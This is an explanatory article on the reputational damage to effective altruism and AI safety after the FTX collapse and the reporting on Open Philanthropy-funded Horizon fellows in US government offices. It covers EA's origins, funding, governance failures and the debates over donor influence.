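# The backlash against effective altruism and AI safety, 2022 to 2026, and its effect on their public standing

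## Effective altruism, AI safety and their standing before November 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. It began in Oxford around 2009 to 2011. AI safety is research and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many of the people in AI safety, and much of its early money, came through EA, but the two are distinct. Between November 2022 and September 2024, three events hurt the reputation of both. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, wiping out the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's two largest donors. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried and failed to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. A fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, ended in a veto. Critics on the left, in the technology industry and later in the Trump administration drew on these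 events. The damage depended partly on the standing EA and AI safety had beforehand.

### What effective altruists do

The effective altruism movement grew out of Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched in 2009 to ask people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity named after the number of hours in a working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) followed in 2012 as an umbrella for the two, as Bajekal (2022) recounted in *Want to Do More Good?*, a TIME cover story. The movement's moral starting point was a 1972 essay in which the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child from a pond should also forgo a new outfit to save a child they cannot see.

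EA added measurement. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, lists among its principles impartiality (giving people no extra weight for being nearby or similar to us) and scope sensitivity (some ways of helping do a hundred times more good than others, and this should guide where the money goes). Effective altruists choose a problem by asking how large, solvable and neglected it is.

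GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in New York in 2007, does the best-known version of this arithmetic. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, its write-up of a December 2024 grant for insecticide-treated bed nets, includes a simplified sum for Nigeria, starting from an arbitrary $1 million:

- Reaching one child under five costs $20.20, so the money reaches about 49,500 children.
- About 22% of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves about 38,500.
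- The nets protect for roughly 1.2 years. Malaria kills about 0.68% of young children there each year, and the nets cut those deaths by 55%. Multiplying through (38,500 × 1.2 × 0.0068 × 0.55) gives about 170 deaths averted.
- That is a little under $5,900 per child's death averted. GiveWell then makes further adjustments, including a 15% deduction for the chance that its money displaces other funders', and ends at about $4,300 per life saved.

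Such estimates let donors compare grants. In March 2020 GiveWell made two grants to the same charity, Malaria Consortium, for the same preventive medicine. GiveWell (2021) estimated that saving a life cost $8,000 in Chad but $2,000 in Burkina Faso, largely because malaria killed more children in Burkina Faso. A donor who cares only about lives saved should fund the work in Burkina Faso until it can't use more money, and then fund the work in Chad. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one life.

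GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness estimates "extremely rough" and does not make recommendations on them alone. It long measured other programmes against the cash transfers of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households. It then concluded from new research that those transfers were three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. A 20% difference between two charities therefore means very little, but a hundredfold difference is probably too large for most errors to explain.

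### From malaria to AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Some effective altruists moved from funding bed nets to these ideas by extending impartiality to future people. They argued that if a child's distance in space does not weaken her claim on our help, neither does her distance in time. Trillions of people may be still to come, and a catastrophe that ended humanity would prevent all of them from living, so even a small cut in its probability could outweigh a large benefit to people alive now. Few people work on preventing such a catastrophe, and effective altruists look for neglected causes.

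AI fits this template well. The leading AI companies aim to build systems that match or exceed people at every task, and people might lose control of such systems. The alignment problem is how to keep them serving human values. *Effective altruism in depth* estimates that only a few thousand researchers work on it, while hundreds of thousands or more make AI more powerful. EA took up a worry that others had raised first. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traced it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who studied threats to humanity at Oxford, and to early research at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California.

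Longtermism is one reason to care about AI safety, but not a necessary one. Someone who expects human-level AI within a couple of decades, and thinks humans could realistically lose control of it, has enough reason to worry about people who are already alive.

Others rejected the whole chain of reasoning. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to study present-day harms of AI, told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good meant working on artificial general intelligence. She saw this as a science-fiction scenario that drew billions of dollars away from starving people. The disagreement is partly about morals but mostly about forecasting, because the number of future people at stake matters only if the scenario could happen.

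### Who paid for what

Open Philanthropy was the largest funder. It began as a project inside GiveWell, then separated and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The AI total, GiveWell's figure and the information about MIRI's donors below come from MIT Technology Review. The other figures come from Bajekal.

| Funder | Whose money | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna | Over $440 million in 2021: a third to global health and development, 28% to longtermist work (including biosecurity and the growth of EA itself), 18% to animal welfare. About $260 million for AI risk since its founding |
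| FTX Future Fund | Sam Bankman-Fried | Over $130 million committed in its first four months, from February 2022, mostly to longtermist causes |
| GiveWell | Individual donors and Open Philanthropy | Over $187 million in 2021 for malaria nets and medicine |
| Individual technology donors | Jaan Tallinn (Skype), Vitalik Buterin (Ethereum), Ben Delo (BitMEX), the Thiel Foundation | MIRI, among others |

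In 2021, Open Philanthropy granted $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell co-founded. It also made large grants to OpenAI and to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Bankman-Fried and colleagues at FTX led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic, an AI company whose founders had left OpenAI, according to *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a post on the EA Forum.

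The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was central to the movement, running its main conferences, supporting local groups and hosting its online forum on a budget of $28 million in 2022. Its legal parent at the time was the charity Effective Ventures. Neither body had authority over donors, members or AI researchers, so nobody could answer for the movement when something went wrong.

### Where the overlap ends

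Zachary Robinson, who now heads CEA, told the news agency AFP that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health had for many years received much more money than AI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since the association with AI safety was hurting the movement when Khaleej Times published the remark in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). But grant figures support his claim about funding. In 2021 Open Philanthropy spent more on global health than on all longtermist causes combined, including AI. GiveWell alone directed around $427 million to health and development in 2025.

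AI safety also receives funding from outside EA, so it is not simply a branch of EA's giving. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, another forum post, charts donations by the main EA funds and warns that its totals leave out academic grants, individual donors and AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

Individuals are harder to classify than budgets. Bajekal had signed the Giving What We Can pledge and was giving about 15% of her pretax income, mostly to global health, climate and animal charities that EA organisations recommend, but she had never been to an EA event until she reported her story. Luke Kemp, by contrast, studied existential risk at Cambridge and was by some definitions a longtermist, yet in 2021 he and his colleague Carla Zoe Cremer circulated a paper that attacked the field for its narrow "techno-utopian" outlook. Kemp thought a handful of funders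 selected, knowingly or not, for ideas they already liked.

Other people have changed their position on EA or would rather not state one. AFP described Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a key figure in EA's early days who now distances himself from it. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy in 2022 and now works at Anthropic. An outsider could reasonably see a single network in these ties, but its members don't all hold the same views, and some people worried about AI are outside it.

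### The 2022 peak

By the summer of 2022, EA was growing by most available measures. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill had put the number of Giving What We Can pledgers at over 3,500 in 2019. Three years later, Bajekal reported more than 7,000 pledgers, over 200 local chapters and about 6,000 people expected at that year's conferences. Foundations aligned with EA made more than $600 million in publicly listed grants in 2021, roughly four times the amount five years earlier. This was only about 0.1% of American giving, but sums that were small relative to charity as a whole could pay for a large part of the work in a small field such as AI safety.

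People expected EA to receive far more money than it had already spent. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes, up from around $10 billion in 2015, and that the movement had about 7,400 active members. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation accounted for $22.5 billion of the total and the FTX founders for $16.5 billion. About 85% of the money therefore depended on two groups of people and a few volatile assets. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash. In a talk later that year, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he said his figures could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

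The figures were certainly unstable. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* used Forbes's mid-2022 estimate of Bankman-Fried's wealth and put the peak close to $50 billion. Bloomberg's estimates that August put the combined wealth of Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried at barely $26 billion.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which made the case for longtermism to a general audience, also came out in August. It received far more publicity than most works of moral philosophy. MacAskill was on the cover of TIME and appeared on the podcasts of Ezra Klein, Tim Ferriss and Sam Harris. The economist Tyler Cowen, introducing him on Conversations with Tyler (2022), called him perhaps the intellectual leader of effective altruism. Elon Musk praised the book, and MacAskill worried that people would confuse his philosophy with Musk's.

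Members were delighted with the press coverage. A commenter under TW123's *Cover story on EA in Time magazine* (2022), a post on the EA Forum, remarked on the "unusual amount of nuanced, high-quality coverage" in mainstream outlets. But some of it was critical. The New Yorker's profile, Lewis-Kraus's *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (2022), asked in its standfirst whether MacAskill's followers had "lost their way" in turning from the global poor to runaway AI. In October, MIT Technology Review called EA a conservative project that left decisions to a small set of technocrats. The main criticisms of EA, that it had rich donors, odd priorities and too few people making decisions, were therefore in print before FTX fell.

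### Four kinds of public standing

"Public standing" covers four things that people tend to run together:

- **How many people know the group.** Polls measure this directly, and search traffic gives a rough idea.
- **How people rate it.** Only those who have heard of a group can have a real opinion of it.
- **Whether its own members trust it.** Member surveys, pledges, donations and conference attendance all bear on this.
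- **Whether policymakers listen to it.** This is policy access: placing staff, being consulted, getting laws passed, and seeing allies elected or appointed.

As EA grew, insiders and officials paid it more attention, but the public apparently did not. *Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?* found that Google searches for the movement's name peaked in 2017 and then fell back to about their 2015 level. Over roughly the same years, committed funds more than quadrupled by Todd's estimate, and sympathisers reached senior government posts in Britain and the United States.

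Access to officials did not bring votes either. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. A political action committee that Bankman-Fried had set up spent $11 million supporting him, but he lost to Andrea Salinas, a more experienced politician. Few locals had heard of Flynn, and many found his emphasis on preventing pandemics far-fetched.

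A fall in reputation can also be much larger among people who know a movement than among the general public. Suppose that 3% of adults recognise a movement's name, so a poll of 1,000 people includes about 30 of them. If a scandal turns ten of those 30 from admirers into critics, the share of all respondents who dislike the movement rises by only one percentage point, which is within the poll's margin of error of about three points. Meanwhile, a few hundred legislative staff, journalists and prospective recruits may have read every article about the scandal, and surveys don't measure effects such as a staffer no longer returning the movement's calls.

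None of the four indicators measures how worried people are about AI. A voter can fear AI without having heard of effective altruism or any AI safety organisation, and a politician can despise effective altruists and still want AI companies regulated.

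## The collapse of FTX

### From earning to give to a crypto exchange

Sam Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT when he met William MacAskill in 2013. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away, which effective altruists call earning to give. Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In autumn 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Alameda was an EA project from the start, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, a March 2023 investigation based on documents and interviews with seven people. The founders planned to give half the profits to EA causes. Almost all the early staff were effective altruists, as were both of the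 people who put up the first capital. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

The firm split within months. In April 2018 four executives confronted Bankman-Fried, accusing him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and lying for his own gain, and offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. He refused, so the rest of the management team left, along with about half of the 30 employees. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer who worked there, told TIME that Alameda had no clear record of its trades and that Bankman-Fried treated the firm's own money and its trading capital as "all one pool". Four years later the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged similar mixing of Alameda's money and FTX customers' deposits.

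Bankman-Fried rebuilt Alameda in Hong Kong with a few close allies. In spring 2019 he started FTX, an exchange where customers could deposit and trade cryptocurrency.

### What the Future Fund promised and paid

In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced that it would give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle give away $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, a moral philosopher, ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who worked with him at FTX and Alameda, also made major contributions to the fund's parent, the FTX Foundation.

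The fund worked unusually fast. It gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications, and funded 4% of them. By late June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million:

| Area | Awards | Amount | Share of the money |
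|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million | 26% |
| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | 23% |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million | 15% |
| Everything else | 95 | $48 million | 36% |

AI received more awards than any other area, but they averaged only about $260,000, compared with $1 million for biological risk. The AI awards included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University, and many grants of a few thousand dollars to students. The fund had paid out more than $160 million by the time it closed in November, according to TIME.

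Bankman-Fried put far more money into AI through an investment than through donations. *How FTX’s collapse impacts AI* (2022), citing the New York Times, reported that FTX had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic accounted for $500 million of this, through the investment round that Bankman-Fried had led, and the others shared about $30 million. FTX was therefore a very large investor in one AI company but a middling donor to AI safety research, and people who say it bankrolled AI safety often confuse the investment with the donations.

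### November 2022

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, as it became clear that FTX could not repay its customers. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded their work, and that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy the next day.

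More than $8 billion of customers' money was missing. John Ray, whom FTX brought in to manage the bankruptcy, told Congress that he had never seen "such an utter failure of corporate controls". Prosecutors alleged that from 2019 Bankman-Fried had spent customers' deposits on Alameda's trading, his own investments, political donations and charity. He pleaded not guilty. A jury convicted him in 2023 of a theft that Quartz put at $10 billion, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

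### Cancelled grants and clawbacks

The fund would not pay grantees what it had promised, and the bankruptcy estate, which gathers a failed company's assets for its creditors, might claw back what they had already received. For example, a small AI safety group that had received $1 million and spent $600,000 of it on salaries could owe the estate $1 million but would have only $400,000 of the grant left. People at some of the AI groups that had taken FTX money told the New York Times anonymously that they feared such claims.

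Some projects at Effective Ventures (EV), the legal parent of CEA, had also spent FTX grants before receiving them, and the money never arrived. EV consisted of one charity in Britain and another in the United States. Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, called this spending "embarrassing" in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). He wrote that the projects had in effect drawn on general funds that nobody had assigned to them.

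In *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, Robinson (2023) announced that EV's two charities had settled with the estate for $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid about $4.2 million, which leaves roughly $22.5 million for the American one. Robinson said the money had come either from FTX or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported it, so new donations to EV's projects would not go to FTX's creditors. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all of its FTX money. Many smaller recipients probably avoided repayment, since, according to court papers for EV's American settlement, suing many of the groups to which EV had passed money would have been uneconomical.

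The lost future donations were much larger. More than a third of the money that 80,000 Hours counted as committed to EA causes in 2021 was to come from the FTX founders. Global health charities could still turn to GiveWell's donors, but longtermist projects, including AI safety, depended more heavily on the few large donors who remained.

### What EA leaders had heard

After the collapse, MacAskill wrote that he had put his trust in Bankman-Fried and that, if Bankman-Fried had lied and misused customers' funds, "he betrayed me". TIME's investigation gave reason to question this account. At least three people had personally warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, according to four people familiar with the conversations and emails that TIME reviewed. Mac Aulay and others had also warned Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The complaints concerned Bankman-Fried's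 honesty, his relationships with subordinates and his registration of Alameda in his name alone after agreeing to share ownership.

TIME's sources said that leaders played these warnings down as ordinary startup quarrels or as one person's word against another's. Bouscal recalled waiting in Stockholm airport in late 2018 while Mac Aulay, a close friend, spoke to MacAskill by phone. From what Mac Aulay told her about the call, Bouscal concluded that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side". A senior member of the community told TIME that some EA leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier disputes at CEA. Leaders still took the matter seriously enough to debate, by the end of 2018, whether Bankman-Fried should stay on CEA's board. He left the board in 2019, and CEA did not tell TIME why.

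None of the people who complained had predicted the fraud. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023), written by one of the staff who had left Alameda, points out that these staff quit before FTX existed and could have had no first-hand knowledge of its improper dealings with Alameda. Prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019. The early staff could tell MacAskill that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and careless with other people's money, but not that he was stealing from FTX customers.

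Comments under the resignation statement by Beckstead and colleagues may explain why that information never reached everyone who was praising Bankman-Fried in public. None of the comments were sworn, and some were anonymous. One commenter at Lightcone, an organisation that had taken a Future Fund grant, wrote that almost everyone they consulted had told them to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people. Those sources asked for confidentiality because they feared he would retaliate. Another commenter had asked around among EA leaders in 2021 and heard only that Alameda had been through a "hard breakup". A former employee remembered telling a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, and thought they had taken it as hyperbole.

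EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. Halperin (2023), a lawyer at Mintz, added that testimony at the trial supported this conclusion, since Ellison, Wang and Singh, who had all pleaded guilty, said that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. This is good evidence that EA's leaders were not accomplices, but it does not address TIME's charge that they had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's character.

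EV published no further details, saying this could reveal confidential information and waive legal privilege. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership*, a post on the EA Forum, objected that leaders' public accounts still conflicted with credible press reports. One conflict was over whether some leaders had ignored a warning, four months before the collapse, that Bankman-Fried was under criminal investigation. Robinson thought a second inquiry would probably fail because witnesses would talk only in confidence, and a report that protected them could not show outsiders that it had been thorough. He also noted that Mintz's investigation and related work had cost over $750,000 in legal fees. These obstacles are real, but the question of how leaders responded to what they had heard remains unanswered.

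Leaders also said very little after the collapse. On its lawyers' advice, EV required its staff and trustees to get central approval for any public statement about FTX, and the lawyers repeatedly blocked MacAskill from posting. EV relaxed the rule in stages from late December. Robinson was unsure whether the policy had been a mistake, because it might have prevented undeserved lawsuits, but he believed it had damaged trust in prominent EA figures and institutions. The warnings had gone to people who ran EA charities and foundations, so this part of the scandal hurt EA's leaders much more directly than it hurt AI safety researchers.

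### Political money

Bankman-Fried's political giving did more to draw AI and pandemic policy into the scandal. His political action committee had already linked him to pandemic prevention by spending on Carrick Flynn, the congressional candidate in Oregon. Prosecutors later alleged that customers' money had also paid for straw donations, which are made in other people's names.

The Future Fund had meanwhile been paying for policy work directly. One grant gave the Federation of American Scientists $1 million to support two researchers on high-skill immigration and AI policy for three years. Another paid a recent law graduate to work on biosecurity. Foundations often fund such posts, but anyone who wanted to dismiss the work could now point out who had paid for it. By December 2022, supporters of a proposal to screen orders for synthetic DNA had lost some of the goodwill that gets a proposal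 read, though the proposal was no weaker than it had been in October.

Flynn's campaign may also have made warnings about Bankman-Fried less likely to spread. When articles praised Bankman-Fried's beanbag and Toyota Corolla, the commenter at Lightcone messaged several people to object, knowing that he lived in one of the most lavish properties in the Bahamas. The commenter wrote that they would probably have contacted more people if they had not been putting so much effort into opposing the promotion of Flynn.

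### Did maximising reasoning license the fraud?

One accusation was that EA's philosophy might have led to Bankman-Fried's deceit. Some effective altruists worried about this themselves, as the New Yorker noted in *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* (2022).

The argument starts from his attitude to risk. Suppose someone with $1 billion can take a bet with a 20% chance of turning it into $10 billion and an 80% chance of losing it all. The expected result is $2 billion, twice the stake. Most people would refuse to bet their own savings this way, because the tenth billion is worth much less to them than the first. But ten times as much money buys roughly ten times as many bed nets, at least until the best opportunities run out, so an altruist who cares only about the expected number of lives saved should take the bet, even though they will probably lose everything.

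Bankman-Fried apparently thought this way. A former Alameda employee recalled him saying publicly that he had bet the whole company on FTX while giving it less than a 20% chance of paying off. Another commenter pointed to interviews in which he accepted utilitarian conclusions that most people would reject. The commenter thought EA circles would have found those answers acceptable at the time.

A third commenter pointed out that the reasoning wrongly assumes losses stop at zero. If losing the bet above also destroys $8 billion of customers' deposits, the expected result falls from $2 billion to minus $4.4 billion (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 8). A careful maximiser should therefore refuse it, even before counting the harm to every cause associated with the donor. But this reply makes honesty depend on the odds. With a 90% chance of success, the expected result becomes plus $8.2 billion, and people who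 have won several large gambles tend to overrate their chances. A firm rule against deceiving people does not have this weakness. MacAskill relied on such a rule after the collapse. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported him as saying that Bankman-Fried had not lived up to EA's morals. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, MacAskill had warned readers against doing bad things in the belief that they were doing good.

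The conduct of effective altruists at Alameda is mixed evidence on whether EA was to blame for the fraud. They made up most of the staff in 2018, when about half of the employees left, many of them over Bankman-Fried's conduct. But the four people who knew about the fraud were also the four whom the Future Fund had named as its main funders. One former colleague did not blame EA for Bankman-Fried's character and suspected that he had always been more interested in power than in doing good, but told readers to give this guess hardly any weight. EA's reasoning probably helps explain how much risk Bankman-Fried took, but it explains his lying less well, since many people who reasoned the same way had objected to it.

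### Were EA's organisations badly governed?

The evidence for this accusation is much stronger, and much of it comes from EV itself. By November 2022 EV housed about a dozen projects with a combined budget of over $100 million. Neither of its charities had a chief executive, so part-time boards made the decisions. In mid-2022 it had one in-house lawyer, who started in July. Beckstead and MacAskill were both trustees of the British charity while Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund.

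The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry in December 2022 and published its findings in May 2024. It concluded in *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that the trustees "acted diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They had set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money that the charity still held, sought clearance from the National Crime Agency, and excluded the two trustees with conflicts of interest from decisions about FTX.

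The Commission was more critical of how the charity had operated before then. It was sometimes unclear whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation. Until October 2022 the charity did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and it had not followed or regularly reviewed its financial policies as its income grew. But the Commission found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

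Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed this as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That is fair about misconduct over FTX, but it omits the weaknesses in governance. Amy Spiller, the Charity Commission's head of investigations, was satisfied that the charity was on "a surer footing for the future".

Robinson maintained that EV had started all its reforms before the Commission reported. The main ones were:

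- **Management.** Both charities appointed chief executives and hired more lawyers and experienced finance staff.
- **Trustees.** Every member of both boards changed. New trustees had to declare investments, gifts and close relationships, and the boards asked about conflicts at every vote.
- **Spending.** Projects had to keep reserves and follow rules on what money they could spend.
- **Donors.** EV began to check the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000.
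- **Structure.** The boards decided to break EV up. CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the other projects would become independent organisations.

All of EV's trustees were replaced, but they left for different reasons, including burnout and a sexual misconduct case unrelated to FTX. One trustee, Becca Kagan, resigned because she thought EV was not reforming enough, according to *We need an independent investigation*, which called it misleading to present such board changes as institutional reform.

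Breaking up EV removed a more basic risk that its projects had shared. They had all belonged to the same two legal entities, so a claim over one project's FTX grant threatened the money and reputation of every other project.

### Did EA lend a donor respectability?

EA had given Bankman-Fried staff and start-up capital as well as a reputation. TIME's sources said that without EA donors, Alameda would have needed months to raise nearly as much money and would never have got such favourable terms. FTX later used EA's language in its marketing, including an advertisement that showed Bankman-Fried beside the line "I'm on crypto because I want to make the biggest global impact for good." Reynolds (2022) noted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that Bankman-Fried had tried to brand himself as the world's "most generous billionaire".

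MacAskill personally vouched for Bankman-Fried. In 2022 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was "remarkably aligned with Sam". When Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him to offer an introduction to Bankman-Fried, whom he called "my collaborator". Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" That year the Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million to CEA and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute. TIME did not allege that MacAskill took any of this money for himself. But he had strong reasons to hope that Bankman-Fried was honest, and several people had told him that Bankman-Fried was not.

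In EA's defence, professional investors had also trusted Bankman-Fried and valued FTX at $32 billion. A philosopher's endorsement probably mattered little to most of the exchange's customers, since few are likely to have heard of effective altruism. It mattered more to the people who might have challenged him. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in EA and his friendship with MacAskill discouraged people from speaking out, particularly if they hoped to work for an EA organisation.

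Refusing money from every donor of doubtful character would also have drawbacks. The commenter at Lightcone had taken a Future Fund grant despite thinking Bankman-Fried dishonest, partly because it would leave other funders with more to spend elsewhere. They still believed that effective altruists could accept money from people with bad values if it was given openly and willingly. Another commenter suggested that grantees should publicly state any reservations about a donor when they accept the money, so that taking it would not look like an endorsement. Doing so would insult the donor, and someone else in the discussion called such openness an uphill struggle against human nature.

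EV chose to be more selective about donors. It drew up an internal list of people whose money it would not take, and at least one project decided not to approach a possible donor as a result. Robinson admitted that the new checks would probably not have uncovered the fraud at FTX, because that would have required at least an expert financial audit. EV's screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misbehaviour, and Bankman-Fried had no criminal record in early 2022. But EV also began to give more weight to judgements of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime, and Alameda's former managers had offered EV's leaders evidence of Bankman-Fried's character in 2018.

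## Reporting on donor-funded AI staff in Washington, and objections from the left

After Bankman-Fried's fall, attention turned to EA's other large donors. On 13 October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna financed, was paying for AI policy staff inside the US government. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the findings for Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, more than a dozen fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

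Nobody alleged a crime. The complaint was about influence, and it threatened AI safety's policy access more directly than the collapse of FTX had.

### How a Horizon fellowship works

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit then about a year old. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026). They need no policy experience, and a notice from Rutgers University describes ten weeks of part-time remote training. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Horizon pays the salary and benefits, so a senator's office gets a full-time specialist whose work it directs without spending any of its own budget. Placements last one or two years,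 and most early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, as Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reported.

Open Philanthropy gave Horizon an initial $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures' grant was 39% of that. Another $14 million came through two charities that pass on other donors' money, so the couple's share could be higher.

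The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows such arrangements. Federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and approved non-profits for up to two years, and can extend the loan for two more. Guidance from the federal Office of Personnel Management, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, lets the agency pay all, some or none of the cost. Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner wrote that the act also covers fellows in Congress, but the guidance describes only assignments to and from federal agencies.

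Federal conflict-of-interest law bars borrowed staff in agencies from taking part in matters in which an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. Horizon is a non-profit with no obvious stake in AI rules, but Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a rule about an employer's finances does not clearly cover those of the employer's donor.

The guidance also tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent jobs or use the programme to help people change careers. A Horizon fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, nevertheless received an offer to continue in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for potential donors, reported that every fellow who had finished stayed in policy or public service. Donors would see this as success, but it also means Horizon's influence can outlast the placements.

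### The charges against Horizon

Lazzaro exaggerated in calling the operation covert, since Horizon lists its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy published its grants. But someone who met a senator's AI adviser had little reason to look up who paid the adviser's salary. Agencies also do not have to report these assignments to the federal personnel office, so outsiders can't easily count them.

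Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to help write its own rules. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves fellows' work entirely to their hosts. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. It also found fellows who had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

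Horizon's reply answers the charge that it gives fellows orders. But Horizon could still have a subtler influence, because by recruiting, training and introducing people it helps decide which experts a busy office meets. There is little evidence that this changed any law. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to write it.

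Critics also thought that the fellows' concerns favoured licensing, and that licensing would benefit large companies. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in audits, lawyers and paperwork. A company that spends billions on AI would hardly notice, but a start-up with $10 million would lose half its money. Large companies might welcome a rule that keeps competitors out. But a requirement limited to the most expensive models would spare most start-ups. The idea could also have come from Sam Altman, who publicly asked for licensing when he testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023.

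Outside money for government technology staff was not new. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salary of a senior official in the White House science office. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to fund a separate group of AI fellows in Congress. These companies had products to sell, so their conflict of interest was more obvious than Open Philanthropy's, but Open Philanthropy's fellows made a more dramatic story because of its link to a movement that Bankman-Fried had made notorious. The Young Turks (2023), a left-wing show, presented the network as billionaire-backed, while the right-wing Daily Caller News Foundation called the same donors "left-wing".

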